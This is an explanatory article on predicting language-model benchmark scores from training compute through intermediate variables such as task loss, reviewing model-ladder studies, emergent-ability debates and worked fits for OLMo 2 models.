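# Predicting benchmark performance from training compute through intermediate variables

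## What the forecast connects, and why it has a middle step

Researchers can estimate how a large language model will score on a benchmark before the model is trained. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers take smaller models whose scores and amounts of training are known, fit a curve relating the two, and extend it to the planned model. Many forecasters do this in two steps. They first use the amount of training to predict a third quantity, called a surrogate variable, and then convert that quantity into a score.

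### Compute, loss and bits

The amount of training usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A standard estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the benchmark performance of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. By this estimate, training that model takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. The small models used to make the forecast took 5.2 × 10²¹ in total, about 3% as much. A set of small models like this, trained by one recipe at increasing scale, is called a ladder, and the larger model is called the target model.

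Compute is a coarse summary of a training run, because the same number of FLOPs can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. Some forecasters therefore keep model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) separate.

During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss, is the average of these losses over text the model did not train on.

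Suppose the correct continuation is two tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 1/4 and the second, given the first, a probability of 1/8. The losses in base-2 logarithms are 2 bits and 3 bits. They add up to 5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/32 for the whole string, and average 2.5 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or about 5.7, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens. If the string takes up ten bytes (an English letter is one byte), the loss is 0.5 bits per byte. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing its losses by 0.693 converts them to bits.

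Task loss is the same calculation applied to the correct answers of one benchmark. Researchers often report it in bits per byte because different models split text into tokens differently, which makes averages per token hard to compare. Bits per byte still depends slightly on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, although Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe it as independent in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should score the same, but on English web text the measure favours a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The models in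 a ladder normally share a tokenizer, so the problem arises mainly when a forecaster mixes models from different developers.

### How answers become a score

Task loss requires only the correct answer, but a benchmark score also requires a rule for deciding what the model answered. Several such rules are in common use.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running evaluations, illustrates two of them with a school science question that asks whether Earth's core consists mainly of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In ranked classification, also called the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluation software appends each answer in turn and computes its loss, and the answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. Long answers accumulate more loss than short ones, so evaluators usually divide by length or make a similar correction. In lettered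 multiple choice, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the software compares the losses of the letters. With four options, the floor in either format is about 25%, the score from guessing.

The choice of format can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with ranked answers and 26.6% with letters, barely above guessing. Mistral-7B instead did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for ranked answers. According to Bhagia and colleagues, models cannot handle the lettered format until they have several billion parameters, while the ranked format shows progress across a wide range of sizes. Forecasters who work from small models therefore tend to predict ranked scores, which do not carry over to the lettered scores that developers often publish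 for large models.

Other benchmarks have the model write its own answer. Exact match gives credit only when the answer agrees with a reference. In the strict version that Biderman and colleagues define, every token of the reference has to be the model's most probable next token. Where a program can check the result, as with code that must pass tests, evaluators sample many attempts and report the pass rate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, use the general form, pass-at-k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If n sampled attempts at a problem include s successes, the estimate is

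pass-at-k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − s failures) / (ways to choose k from all n attempts).

One success in ten attempts gives a pass-at-1 of 10% and a pass-at-5 of 50%. For free-form answers the floor is effectively zero.

### Why small models may show no trend

Loss is the easy part to forecast. It tends to follow a power law in compute,

L(C) = E + A / C^α,

where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants to fit. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part by the same proportion; if α is 0.1, by about 21%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve of this form that the company fitted to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code with high accuracy.

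Benchmark accuracy is harder to predict, partly because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which performance stays near random until models reach a certain scale and then rises far above random, so a curve fitted to the small models' results would not have predicted the rise.

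A recent case comes from Delphi, an open series of models pretrained at twelve compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, accuracy stays at its floor until about 10²² FLOPs, and the largest model scores 25.9%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary curve from compute to accuracy. Even when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOPs, its prediction for the largest model was 12 percentage points too low.

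Forecasting a score directly from compute can work when the small models already score above chance. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it set aside the 15 hardest problems and fitted the curve only where every model solved every problem at least once, given enough attempts. This excluded problems that some of the small models never solved, which are the hardest to forecast.

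### Two functions and one assumption

The alternative is to go through the surrogate variable:

surrogate = f(compute)

score = g(surrogate)

The forecast is then g(f(C)), with C the target model's compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the version that runs from compute to loss and from loss to score the traditional approach. The first-stage fit, f, is usually a power law, in compute or in N and D separately. The second-stage fit, g, is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For a loss L one can write it as

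score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up and k sets the steepness.

An invented example shows how a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. With a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, L₀ = 0.8 bits per byte and k = 10, the score rises from 25% to 26%, 34%, 63% and 91% as the loss falls from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance moves a score near the floor by about a point, so nobody could tell the first two models apart by accuracy, although their losses clearly differ. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a model never rose above chance on ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers still followed a smooth curve.

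The middle step does not entirely remove the problem of the floor, because the forecaster still needs some models that score above it to fit g, or has to assume the shape of the curve. But the middle step does provide more data. Bhagia and colleagues had only 16 finished training runs for the first stage, but they could use about 1,400 snapshots saved during training for the second, since a half-trained model also has a loss and a score. Researchers still disagree about whether the middle step improves predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a direct fit, which uses a single curve from compute to score, predicted better than two-stage fits in its experiments.

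Papers use various names for the intermediate variable, including intermediate feature, proxy metric and capability metric, but nearly all the candidates are either losses or capability scores. The loss can be pretraining loss on general text or task loss on a benchmark's answers. A capability score is a number that a forecaster infers from a model's results on many benchmarks and treats as the model's underlying ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that within a family of models, such scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A sigmoid then links the scores to performance on the benchmark of interest.

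The method assumes that two models with the same surrogate value will get the same score, regardless of their size, training data or compute.

Within a single ladder, the assumption is fairly weak. It requires only that a small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly score alike when their losses match, and Bhagia and colleagues found that points from their different models did tend to fall on one shared sigmoid. The assumption is much stronger when it covers models trained with different recipes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared over 6,000 model snapshots and found that, at equal loss on general text, changing the architecture barely altered the loss on benchmark answers, while changing the pretraining data altered it substantially. The assumption therefore came close to holding for models trained on the same data, although the study measured loss on benchmark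 answers rather than benchmark scores.

Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with the benchmark scores of 85 versions of one network, all trained on the same documents but with different tokenizers. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on GSM8K, while a reliable surrogate would have a correlation near −1. The models were so similar that their scores spread only 1.2 to 2.4 times as widely as run-to-run noise, which weakens this evidence against the assumption. But the least noisy benchmark had the weakest correlation, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the result.

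### Who makes these forecasts

Model developers have the most immediate use for these forecasts, since they must choose data and settings before the expensive run begins. Small models score at chance on maths, code and multiple-choice questions, so *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used bits per byte on benchmark answers to pick a data mixture. It measured this for many models of 30 million parameters trained on different mixtures, fitted a regression for each task, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average. This step did not need g, because the surrogate is enough to rank mixtures. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports bits per byte on 19 tasks for the same reason. *Blu-WERP* (2025), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, fits both functions to models of up to about a billion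 parameters and estimates the accuracy that each dataset would give at a larger scale.

Safety teams want to know in advance when a dangerous capability will arrive. OpenAI gave this as a reason to register predictions before large training runs. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a sample safety framework based largely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework includes a section for estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers, though a developer could make these estimates in many ways.

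Developers of leading models mostly no longer disclose training compute, which makes forecasting harder for people outside the companies. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) kept the two functions but used a model's release date as the input instead of compute. They predicted a capability score from the release date, then benchmark results from that score. The score was the rating that models earn when people vote between pairs of answers. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup, and 87% with a carefully tuned one.

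## Choosing which loss to measure

A forecaster who uses loss as the surrogate variable has to choose which text to measure it on. The table lists the main candidates, from the most general to the closest to the benchmark. All of them require the model's token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually have only for open ones.

| Loss on | What the forecaster needs | Main weakness |
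|---|---|---|
| General text | Text the models did not train on | Mostly unrelated to the benchmark |
| Text from the benchmark's domain | Fresh text on the same subject | No rule for choosing the text |
| The correct answer | Reference answers | Leaves out the wrong options |
| All the answer options | A fixed list of options | Harder to predict from compute |
| A written-out solution | Solutions by people or a stronger model | Favours models that reason like the solution's author |

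### General text

Developers already track pretraining loss during training, so obtaining it takes almost no extra work. The same first-stage fit, from compute to loss, can also be used for every benchmark. But most general text is unrelated to any given benchmark. Getting better at predicting recipes lowers the loss as much as an equal gain on proofs, even if the benchmark tests only math.

Loss on web text can be a poor predictor of benchmark performance. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on ten million tokens of web text. They compared this ranking with the models' ranking by accuracy on six hard benchmarks, including competition maths and graduate-level science. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the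 same order. This is a harsh test because the models had gone through different kinds of post-training (training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning), which changes how a model predicts ordinary text. Pretraining loss should do much better on a ladder of models that share one recipe and have had no post-training.

Within a single training run, measuring loss may not improve predictions. Patel and colleagues also took snapshots of OLMo 3 7B from its first 80,000 training steps, fitted curves to its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested them at 1.4 million steps. Predictions from web-text loss were off by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.5 for predictions made directly from the number of steps. When model size and data are fixed, the loss depends almost entirely on how long training has lasted, so it adds little information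 to the step count.

### Text from the benchmark's domain

A forecaster can measure loss on text that resembles the benchmark but isn't taken from it, such as code when predicting scores on programming problems. The best-known evidence for this approach is in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to compression because a program can use a model's predictions to compress text without losing information, and the number of bits it needs is the model's loss on that text, so a model with a lower loss is a better compressor.

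Huang and colleagues measured bits per character for 31 public base models (models that have only been pretrained) on web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and maths. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a linear fit predicted the average score with an error of about 3.1 points. Such a close relation is surprising because the models came from many developers and had different tokenizers, training data and architectures.

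The correlation depends heavily on how well the text matches the benchmark. It became much weaker when the researchers paired the maths benchmarks with web pages, or the knowledge benchmarks with code. Smaller mismatches also weakened it. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. When models solved GSM8K's word problems by writing short programs, a mixture of Python code and maths papers worked better than either alone. These results make sense in hindsight, but the researchers had no method for finding the right text in advance.

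They also left out the cases hardest to forecast. They studied only models that already performed reasonably well, so their line does not cover scores near the floor. They dropped three Qwen models from the maths fit because the models had probably trained on some of the benchmark questions. Those models mostly scored above the line, as expected if training on the questions raises a score without improving the model's predictions of other text.

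Later work on code found a curved relationship between bits per character and benchmark scores, where earlier work had found a linear one. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer code models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages. They first gave each model a little extra training on the expected answer formats, because a model can fail a coding benchmark just by returning its answer in the wrong form. This training reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on one benchmark from 136 to 1. The logarithm of the average score was then close to linear in bits per character (correlation −0.956), so equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by a roughly constant factor instead of adding a constant number of points.

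Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only a part of this curve that looks straight. They report a fitting error of 0.057 for the logarithmic version and 0.115 for the linear one, but the first figure seems to be an error in the logarithm of the score, in which case the two are not directly comparable. Their results for separate tasks are a bigger problem for forecasters, because a domain loss that predicts an average well may still predict any one benchmark poorly. The fit was clearly worse for each task than for the average across tasks, and code repair, which had few and difficult test cases, scattered the most.

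### The correct answer

Task loss is measured on the benchmark's own reference answers, so researchers don't have to guess which text to use. Much of its appeal comes from a dispute about whether large models really gain abilities suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is about pⁿ. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the reference answer. It is roughly n(1 − p), which falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5 in the same example. Both formulas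 treat errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer et al. acknowledge is untrue.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On the longer answers, accuracy jumped with model size, while edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

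Later studies found limits to using smoother metrics. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. It was also only loosely related to exact match, the score people usually care about. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all. Some jumps persist as differences between training runs with different random seeds, and these runs can fall into two separate groups.

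The 2023 argument gives forecasters a good reason to measure something smooth, but it leaves open whether the smooth quantity can be converted back into a score. The conversion looks manageable for exact match with short answers, because the score depends mainly on the probability of the correct tokens. Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the other options.

### The wrong answers

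On a multiple-choice question with only two plausible options, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. Both are low because the model spreads its probability over all the text that could follow the question, not just the listed options. A larger model might give the correct option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
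| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Task loss | 5.64 bits | 4.64 bits |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer's share of the two | 67% | 44% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The task loss improves by one bit, but the answer goes from right to wrong. The Brier score reflects this change. It is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share of the probability and its target value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

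How often does this happen? *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues, follows the calculation through the same stages on real models. The researchers used five model families, most of them with several snapshots from training, and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between training compute and the model's result, and they repeated this after every stage of the calculation:

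1. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. They converted the log-probability into an ordinary probability. This preserves the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed exactly the same.
3. They divided by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share. Now only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
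4. They turned the shares into a score. The Brier score changed little, but accuracy lowered the correlations further.

The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The full ordering of the measures, from log-probability down to accuracy, held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers checked.

Part of the drop in correlation at the last stage occurs because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1. If a family of models switches once from wrong to right, halfway up the range of compute, the correlation can reach only about 0.87. If every model gets the question right, the correlation is undefined. The share is continuous, so this doesn't explain the drop at the third stage. That drop comes from the wrong options and is the paper's most important result.

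Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these movements do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. A wrong option's gain in probability changes the score only when that option was already close to overtaking the correct one. Their argument is right, but it does not show that a benchmark's average score is unpredictable. The correlations are for single questions, and an average over a thousand questions can rise smoothly even when most of them are erratic. The models in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder tended to fall on one shared sigmoid, which suggests that this often happens when models share a recipe. Prediction is more likely to fail when a new recipe changes which wrong answers seem plausible.

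A forecaster could therefore use the share or the Brier score as the surrogate variable. Both are closer to accuracy than task loss is, so the second-stage fit should become easier. But they are less closely tied to compute, so the first-stage fit becomes harder, and it is not clear that the forecast improves overall. The alternative is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues left to future work. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which gives some reason for hope. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Benchmarks with free-form answers have no list of wrong options, so neither approach applies.

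### A written-out solution

Task loss is also harder to use on reasoning benchmarks, where the reference answer may be a bare letter or number. A small model has seen little text in which such an answer directly follows a hard question, so its loss on the answer may depend mostly on how unusual the format is. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) replaced the benchmarks' own answers with reasoning written by a leading model. This lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss across five benchmarks by about 75%, which suggests that the new text was much more like the model's training data.

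The rBridge method also weights some tokens more than others. It multiplies the small model's loss on each token by the leading model's confidence in that token, after rescaling the confidence values to make their differences larger. This is meant to emphasise steps that matter to the solution over formatting and incidental wording. Confidence is a doubtful guide to importance, though, because a strong model can also assign high confidence to a routine phrase.

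Koh and colleagues tested the method on models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on up to 3.75 trillion tokens of the same data. At 15 points in training, they measured the small model in several ways and fitted curves from each measure to the large model's score on six benchmarks of maths, science, common sense and code. The small model's own accuracy explained 30% of the variation in the large model's scores, and its loss on the benchmarks' answers explained 49%. Measuring loss on the written-out reasoning instead raised this to 87% and accounted for nearly all the gain, since weighting the tokens left the figure almost unchanged. Weighting reduced the average error on points held out of the fit from 1.46 to 1.38 percentage points.

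The loss on the benchmarks' own answers explained about 85% of the variation on GSM8K and MATH500, but less than 20% on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. This may be because both maths benchmarks come with worked solutions. If so, forecasters who use such benchmarks already have most of the benefit.

These percentages somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers compared the two models after equal amounts of training, so any quantity that changes steadily during training would fit well, and most of the held-out points lay between points used for the fit. A better test applied curves fitted on one training dataset to another. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new data, rBridge predicted a GSM8K score of 8.2%, close to the actual 8.3%, but its CommonsenseQA prediction was almost 10 points too high. It correctly picked the better of the two datasets on all five benchmarks,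 though two datasets are a very small sample.

Patel and colleagues took the idea further. They also run the model over expert solutions, but they compute ten quantities at each token, including the loss, the model's uncertainty, and whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. They average each quantity in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is unsure:

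score = sum of (weight × quantity) / sum of weights.

This gives 80 candidate surrogates from a single pass over the text. The method needs only the words of the solution, which people or closed models can write, whereas rBridge also needs the stronger model's probabilities.

Across the 18 reasoning models, web-text loss had a rank correlation of 0.36 with accuracy, and rBridge did no better, at 0.33. The best single measure reached 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81. The researchers fitted the combination on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, but the test included the models used in the fit. A model that does well on four reasoning benchmarks will probably do well on two more, so the comparison with web-text loss and rBridge does not show whether the combination is better than ranking the models by their scores on the first four.

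Results within the OLMo 3 training run were also mixed. Curves based on the new measures missed the final accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points, less than half the error of curves based on web-text loss or the number of steps, but they were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable on the rest. That is hard to accept for ARC-Easy, where it missed by 4.9 points and web-text loss by 0.1, or for OpenBookQA, where it missed by 6.9 points and the step count by almost nothing. All ten results come from one model. The best measure also varied from task to task, so a forecaster has to select among 80 candidates using early data and risks choosing one that fits by luck.

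The evidence for these measures is stronger when they are used to compare training datasets. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to rank 25 datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would score after training on each. Their best measure ordered over 85% of pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. Patel and colleagues identified the best measure after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues found a similar advantage for rBridge on the same collection of datasets, where it needed at least 100 times less compute than the alternatives they tried. Neither result shows that the measures can predict an actual score.

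### Keeping the individual tokens

All these surrogates, weighted or not, reduce a model's predictions to an average. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately unsure of every token and the other is certain of most tokens and badly wrong about a few. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) argues that averaging discards information a forecaster could use. It introduces NeuNeu, a small neural network that predicts a language model's benchmark accuracy later in training from the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text, its accuracies so far, and the amount of compute between those measurements.

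NeuNeu's training set was 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets, with results on 66 tasks. The tests used runs with a new random seed, runs on a dataset it had not been trained on, and runs from other model families with up to 12 billion parameters. In each test, NeuNeu received the accuracies from the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. The main baseline was the usual sigmoid from average loss to accuracy, fitted separately for each task. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the sigmoids. Its prediction ranges, which were meant to contain 80% of outcomes, contained 77.6%.

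Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true future loss, which they call a strict advantage because it removed the first-stage error. But NeuNeu also had an advantage, because its input included the new run's scores so far. The sigmoids came from other runs and were not adjusted to the new one. A version of the network that received only the accuracies, with no loss, achieved about 90% of the improvement. Token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%, or roughly 0.16 percentage points. Adding the average loss to the accuracies did not help.

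The experiment supports the claim that averaging discards useful information, but it recovers only a small amount. It is much stronger evidence for using a run's early scores when they exist. NeuNeu needs those scores, so it cannot make a forecast for a model that nobody has begun to train.

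## Fitting the two curves and joining them

The ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues shows how to fit both curves and join them, and it includes the constants of every curve, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic. The researchers forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. The ladder used about 1% of the two models' combined compute. Both models already existed, so the researchers had more room to adjust the method than if they had registered their predictions in advance.

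### The ladder

The ladder has models of four sizes, with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for 16 runs in total. Twenty tokens per parameter is a common estimate of the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Developers often use far more, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. The 7B target model was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter. The forecast therefore had to extrapolate to a model five times larger than any in the ladder, trained on 15 times as many tokens.

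All the models share a basic architecture, a data mixture and a learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. It rises briefly at the start, then falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, and the loss improves noticeably during that fall. A snapshot from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than a finished run on the same number of tokens, so only finished runs are suitable for the first-stage fit. The 7B target's training stopped at 3.9 trillion of a planned 5 trillion tokens, before the learning rate had finished falling, so the researchers trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to its intended final value.

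### From size and data to loss

For the first stage, the researchers used the same formula on every benchmark:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

L is the task loss in bits per byte. The first term is the part of the loss that a larger model would remove, and the second is the part that more data would remove. E is what would remain with unlimited size and data. The researchers fitted the five constants (A, B, α, β and E) separately for each benchmark, using one point per run. To reduce noise, each point was the average loss over the run's last five snapshots. For MMLU, the collection of exam questions, the result was

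L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45.

For the largest ladder run, the three terms are 0.31, 0.18 and 0.45, which add up to 0.94 bits per byte. For the 7B target they are 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, or 0.75 in total. If the curve is right, extra data could lower the 7B model's loss by at most 0.09.

The curves fit the ladder models with an average error of 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. On the target models, the average error was 5.2% for the 7B and 6.6% for the 13B. A close fit to the ladder is weak evidence of a good forecast, because a curve with five adjustable constants can pass near 16 points and still be wrong beyond them.

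### From loss to score

The second-stage fit is a sigmoid with four constants. For MMLU it was

score = 0.26 + 0.74 / (1 + e^(4.83(L − 0.62))).

The fitted floor of 26% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. To join the two curves, the forecaster puts the predicted loss into the sigmoid. The largest ladder run's loss of 0.94 corresponds to a score of about 39%, and the 7B target's predicted loss of 0.75 gives a forecast of about 51.5%.

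The 7B model scored about 49%, and the researchers' forecast was within 0.6 points of that. The calculation above is further off because the published exponents have only two decimal places. N and D are so large that a change of 0.005 in an exponent changes its term by more than a tenth. Anyone who reuses published scaling curves should ask for the unrounded constants.

To prepare the roughly 1,400 snapshots for this fit, Bhagia and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each run, where the measurements were noisiest, and replaced each loss and score with a moving average over five snapshots. They also added an artificial point, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, because the small models were too weak on some tasks to show where the curve levels off.

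This anchor point is reasonable, since a model with zero loss gives the correct answer a probability of 1. But it is an assumption about the upper part of the curve, where the ladder has no data, and a point so far from the others can influence the fit disproportionately. The 1,400 snapshots also carry less information than 1,400 independent models would, because they come from only 16 runs and neighbouring snapshots of a run are nearly the same model.

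### How close the forecasts came

The study covered eight multiple-choice benchmarks in the ranked format. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and Social IQa covers social situations. CommonsenseQA tests general knowledge, and OpenBookQA and the two ARC benchmarks test school science.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss, 7B / 13B | Error in final score (points), 7B / 13B |
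|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% / 0.2% | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| PIQA | 2.0% / 2.7% | 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% / 3.6% | 1.2 / 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% / 1.2% | 1.2 / 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% / 18.5% | 3.1 / 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% / 0.9% | 5.2 / 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% / 16.0% | 8.0 / 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% / 9.4% | 10.4 / 11.1 |
| Average | 5.2% / 6.6% | 3.8 / 4.2 |

On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts for both models were within about 2 points of the actual scores, which is accurate enough for many decisions about a training run. An error of 10 points is too large, because the 7B model was forecast to score only about 12 points higher on MMLU than the largest ladder run.

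The ARC forecasts failed mainly in the first stage, where the curves predicted too high a loss and therefore too low a score. On ARC-Easy, the fitted exponent for model size was 0.66, compared with 0.23 on MMLU. Such a large exponent makes the size term shrink quickly, so the curve implied that billion-parameter models already had most of the benefit of size. The fitted E was 0.56 bits per byte, which is above the 7B model's actual loss of about 0.53, as implied by the reported error. A fast fall towards a high E and a slow fall towards a low one look much the same over the range of the ladder, so they are hard to distinguish with sixteen runs.

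CommonsenseQA had the opposite problem. Its fitted E was 0.00, which would mean that a large enough model could predict every answer with certainty, and the predicted losses were too low. The predicted scores were still within 4 points of the actual ones because the sigmoid for this task is shallow, so a large error in loss causes only a moderate error in accuracy. On OpenBookQA the predicted loss was almost right, and the error came from the sigmoid. That benchmark has only 500 questions, so chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 2 points.

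The researchers also tested smaller ladders. When the ladder used 0.1% of the 7B target's compute, the error on MMLU was about 12% of the score, compared with 1.3% for the full ladder, which used 3.2%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the same models for longer. They then used the full ladder to forecast a third OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, and took over 200 times the ladder's compute. Errors were larger overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

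### Changing the inputs or the surrogate

A forecaster who knows only the target's total compute can replace the first-stage formula with L = A / C^α + E. This version ignores how the compute is split between model size and data, which can make the forecast inaccurate. By the MMLU formula above, using the 7B target's compute to train a 1.3B model would give a loss of 0.82 instead of 0.75 and lower accuracy by about 5 points.

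Bhagia and colleagues therefore recommend using N and D. Their results support this less clearly than the argument does. The compute-only curve fitted the ladder worse on every task, and its error on MMLU loss was 4.3% for the 7B target, compared with 1.3% when N and D were separate. But averaged over all eight tasks, the compute-only curve predicted the targets' losses slightly better, with errors of 4.4% and 5.9%. Its advantage came from the two ARC tasks, where the extra constants made the more flexible curve's predictions worse. With few runs, a simpler formula can be safer even when it is known to omit something relevant.

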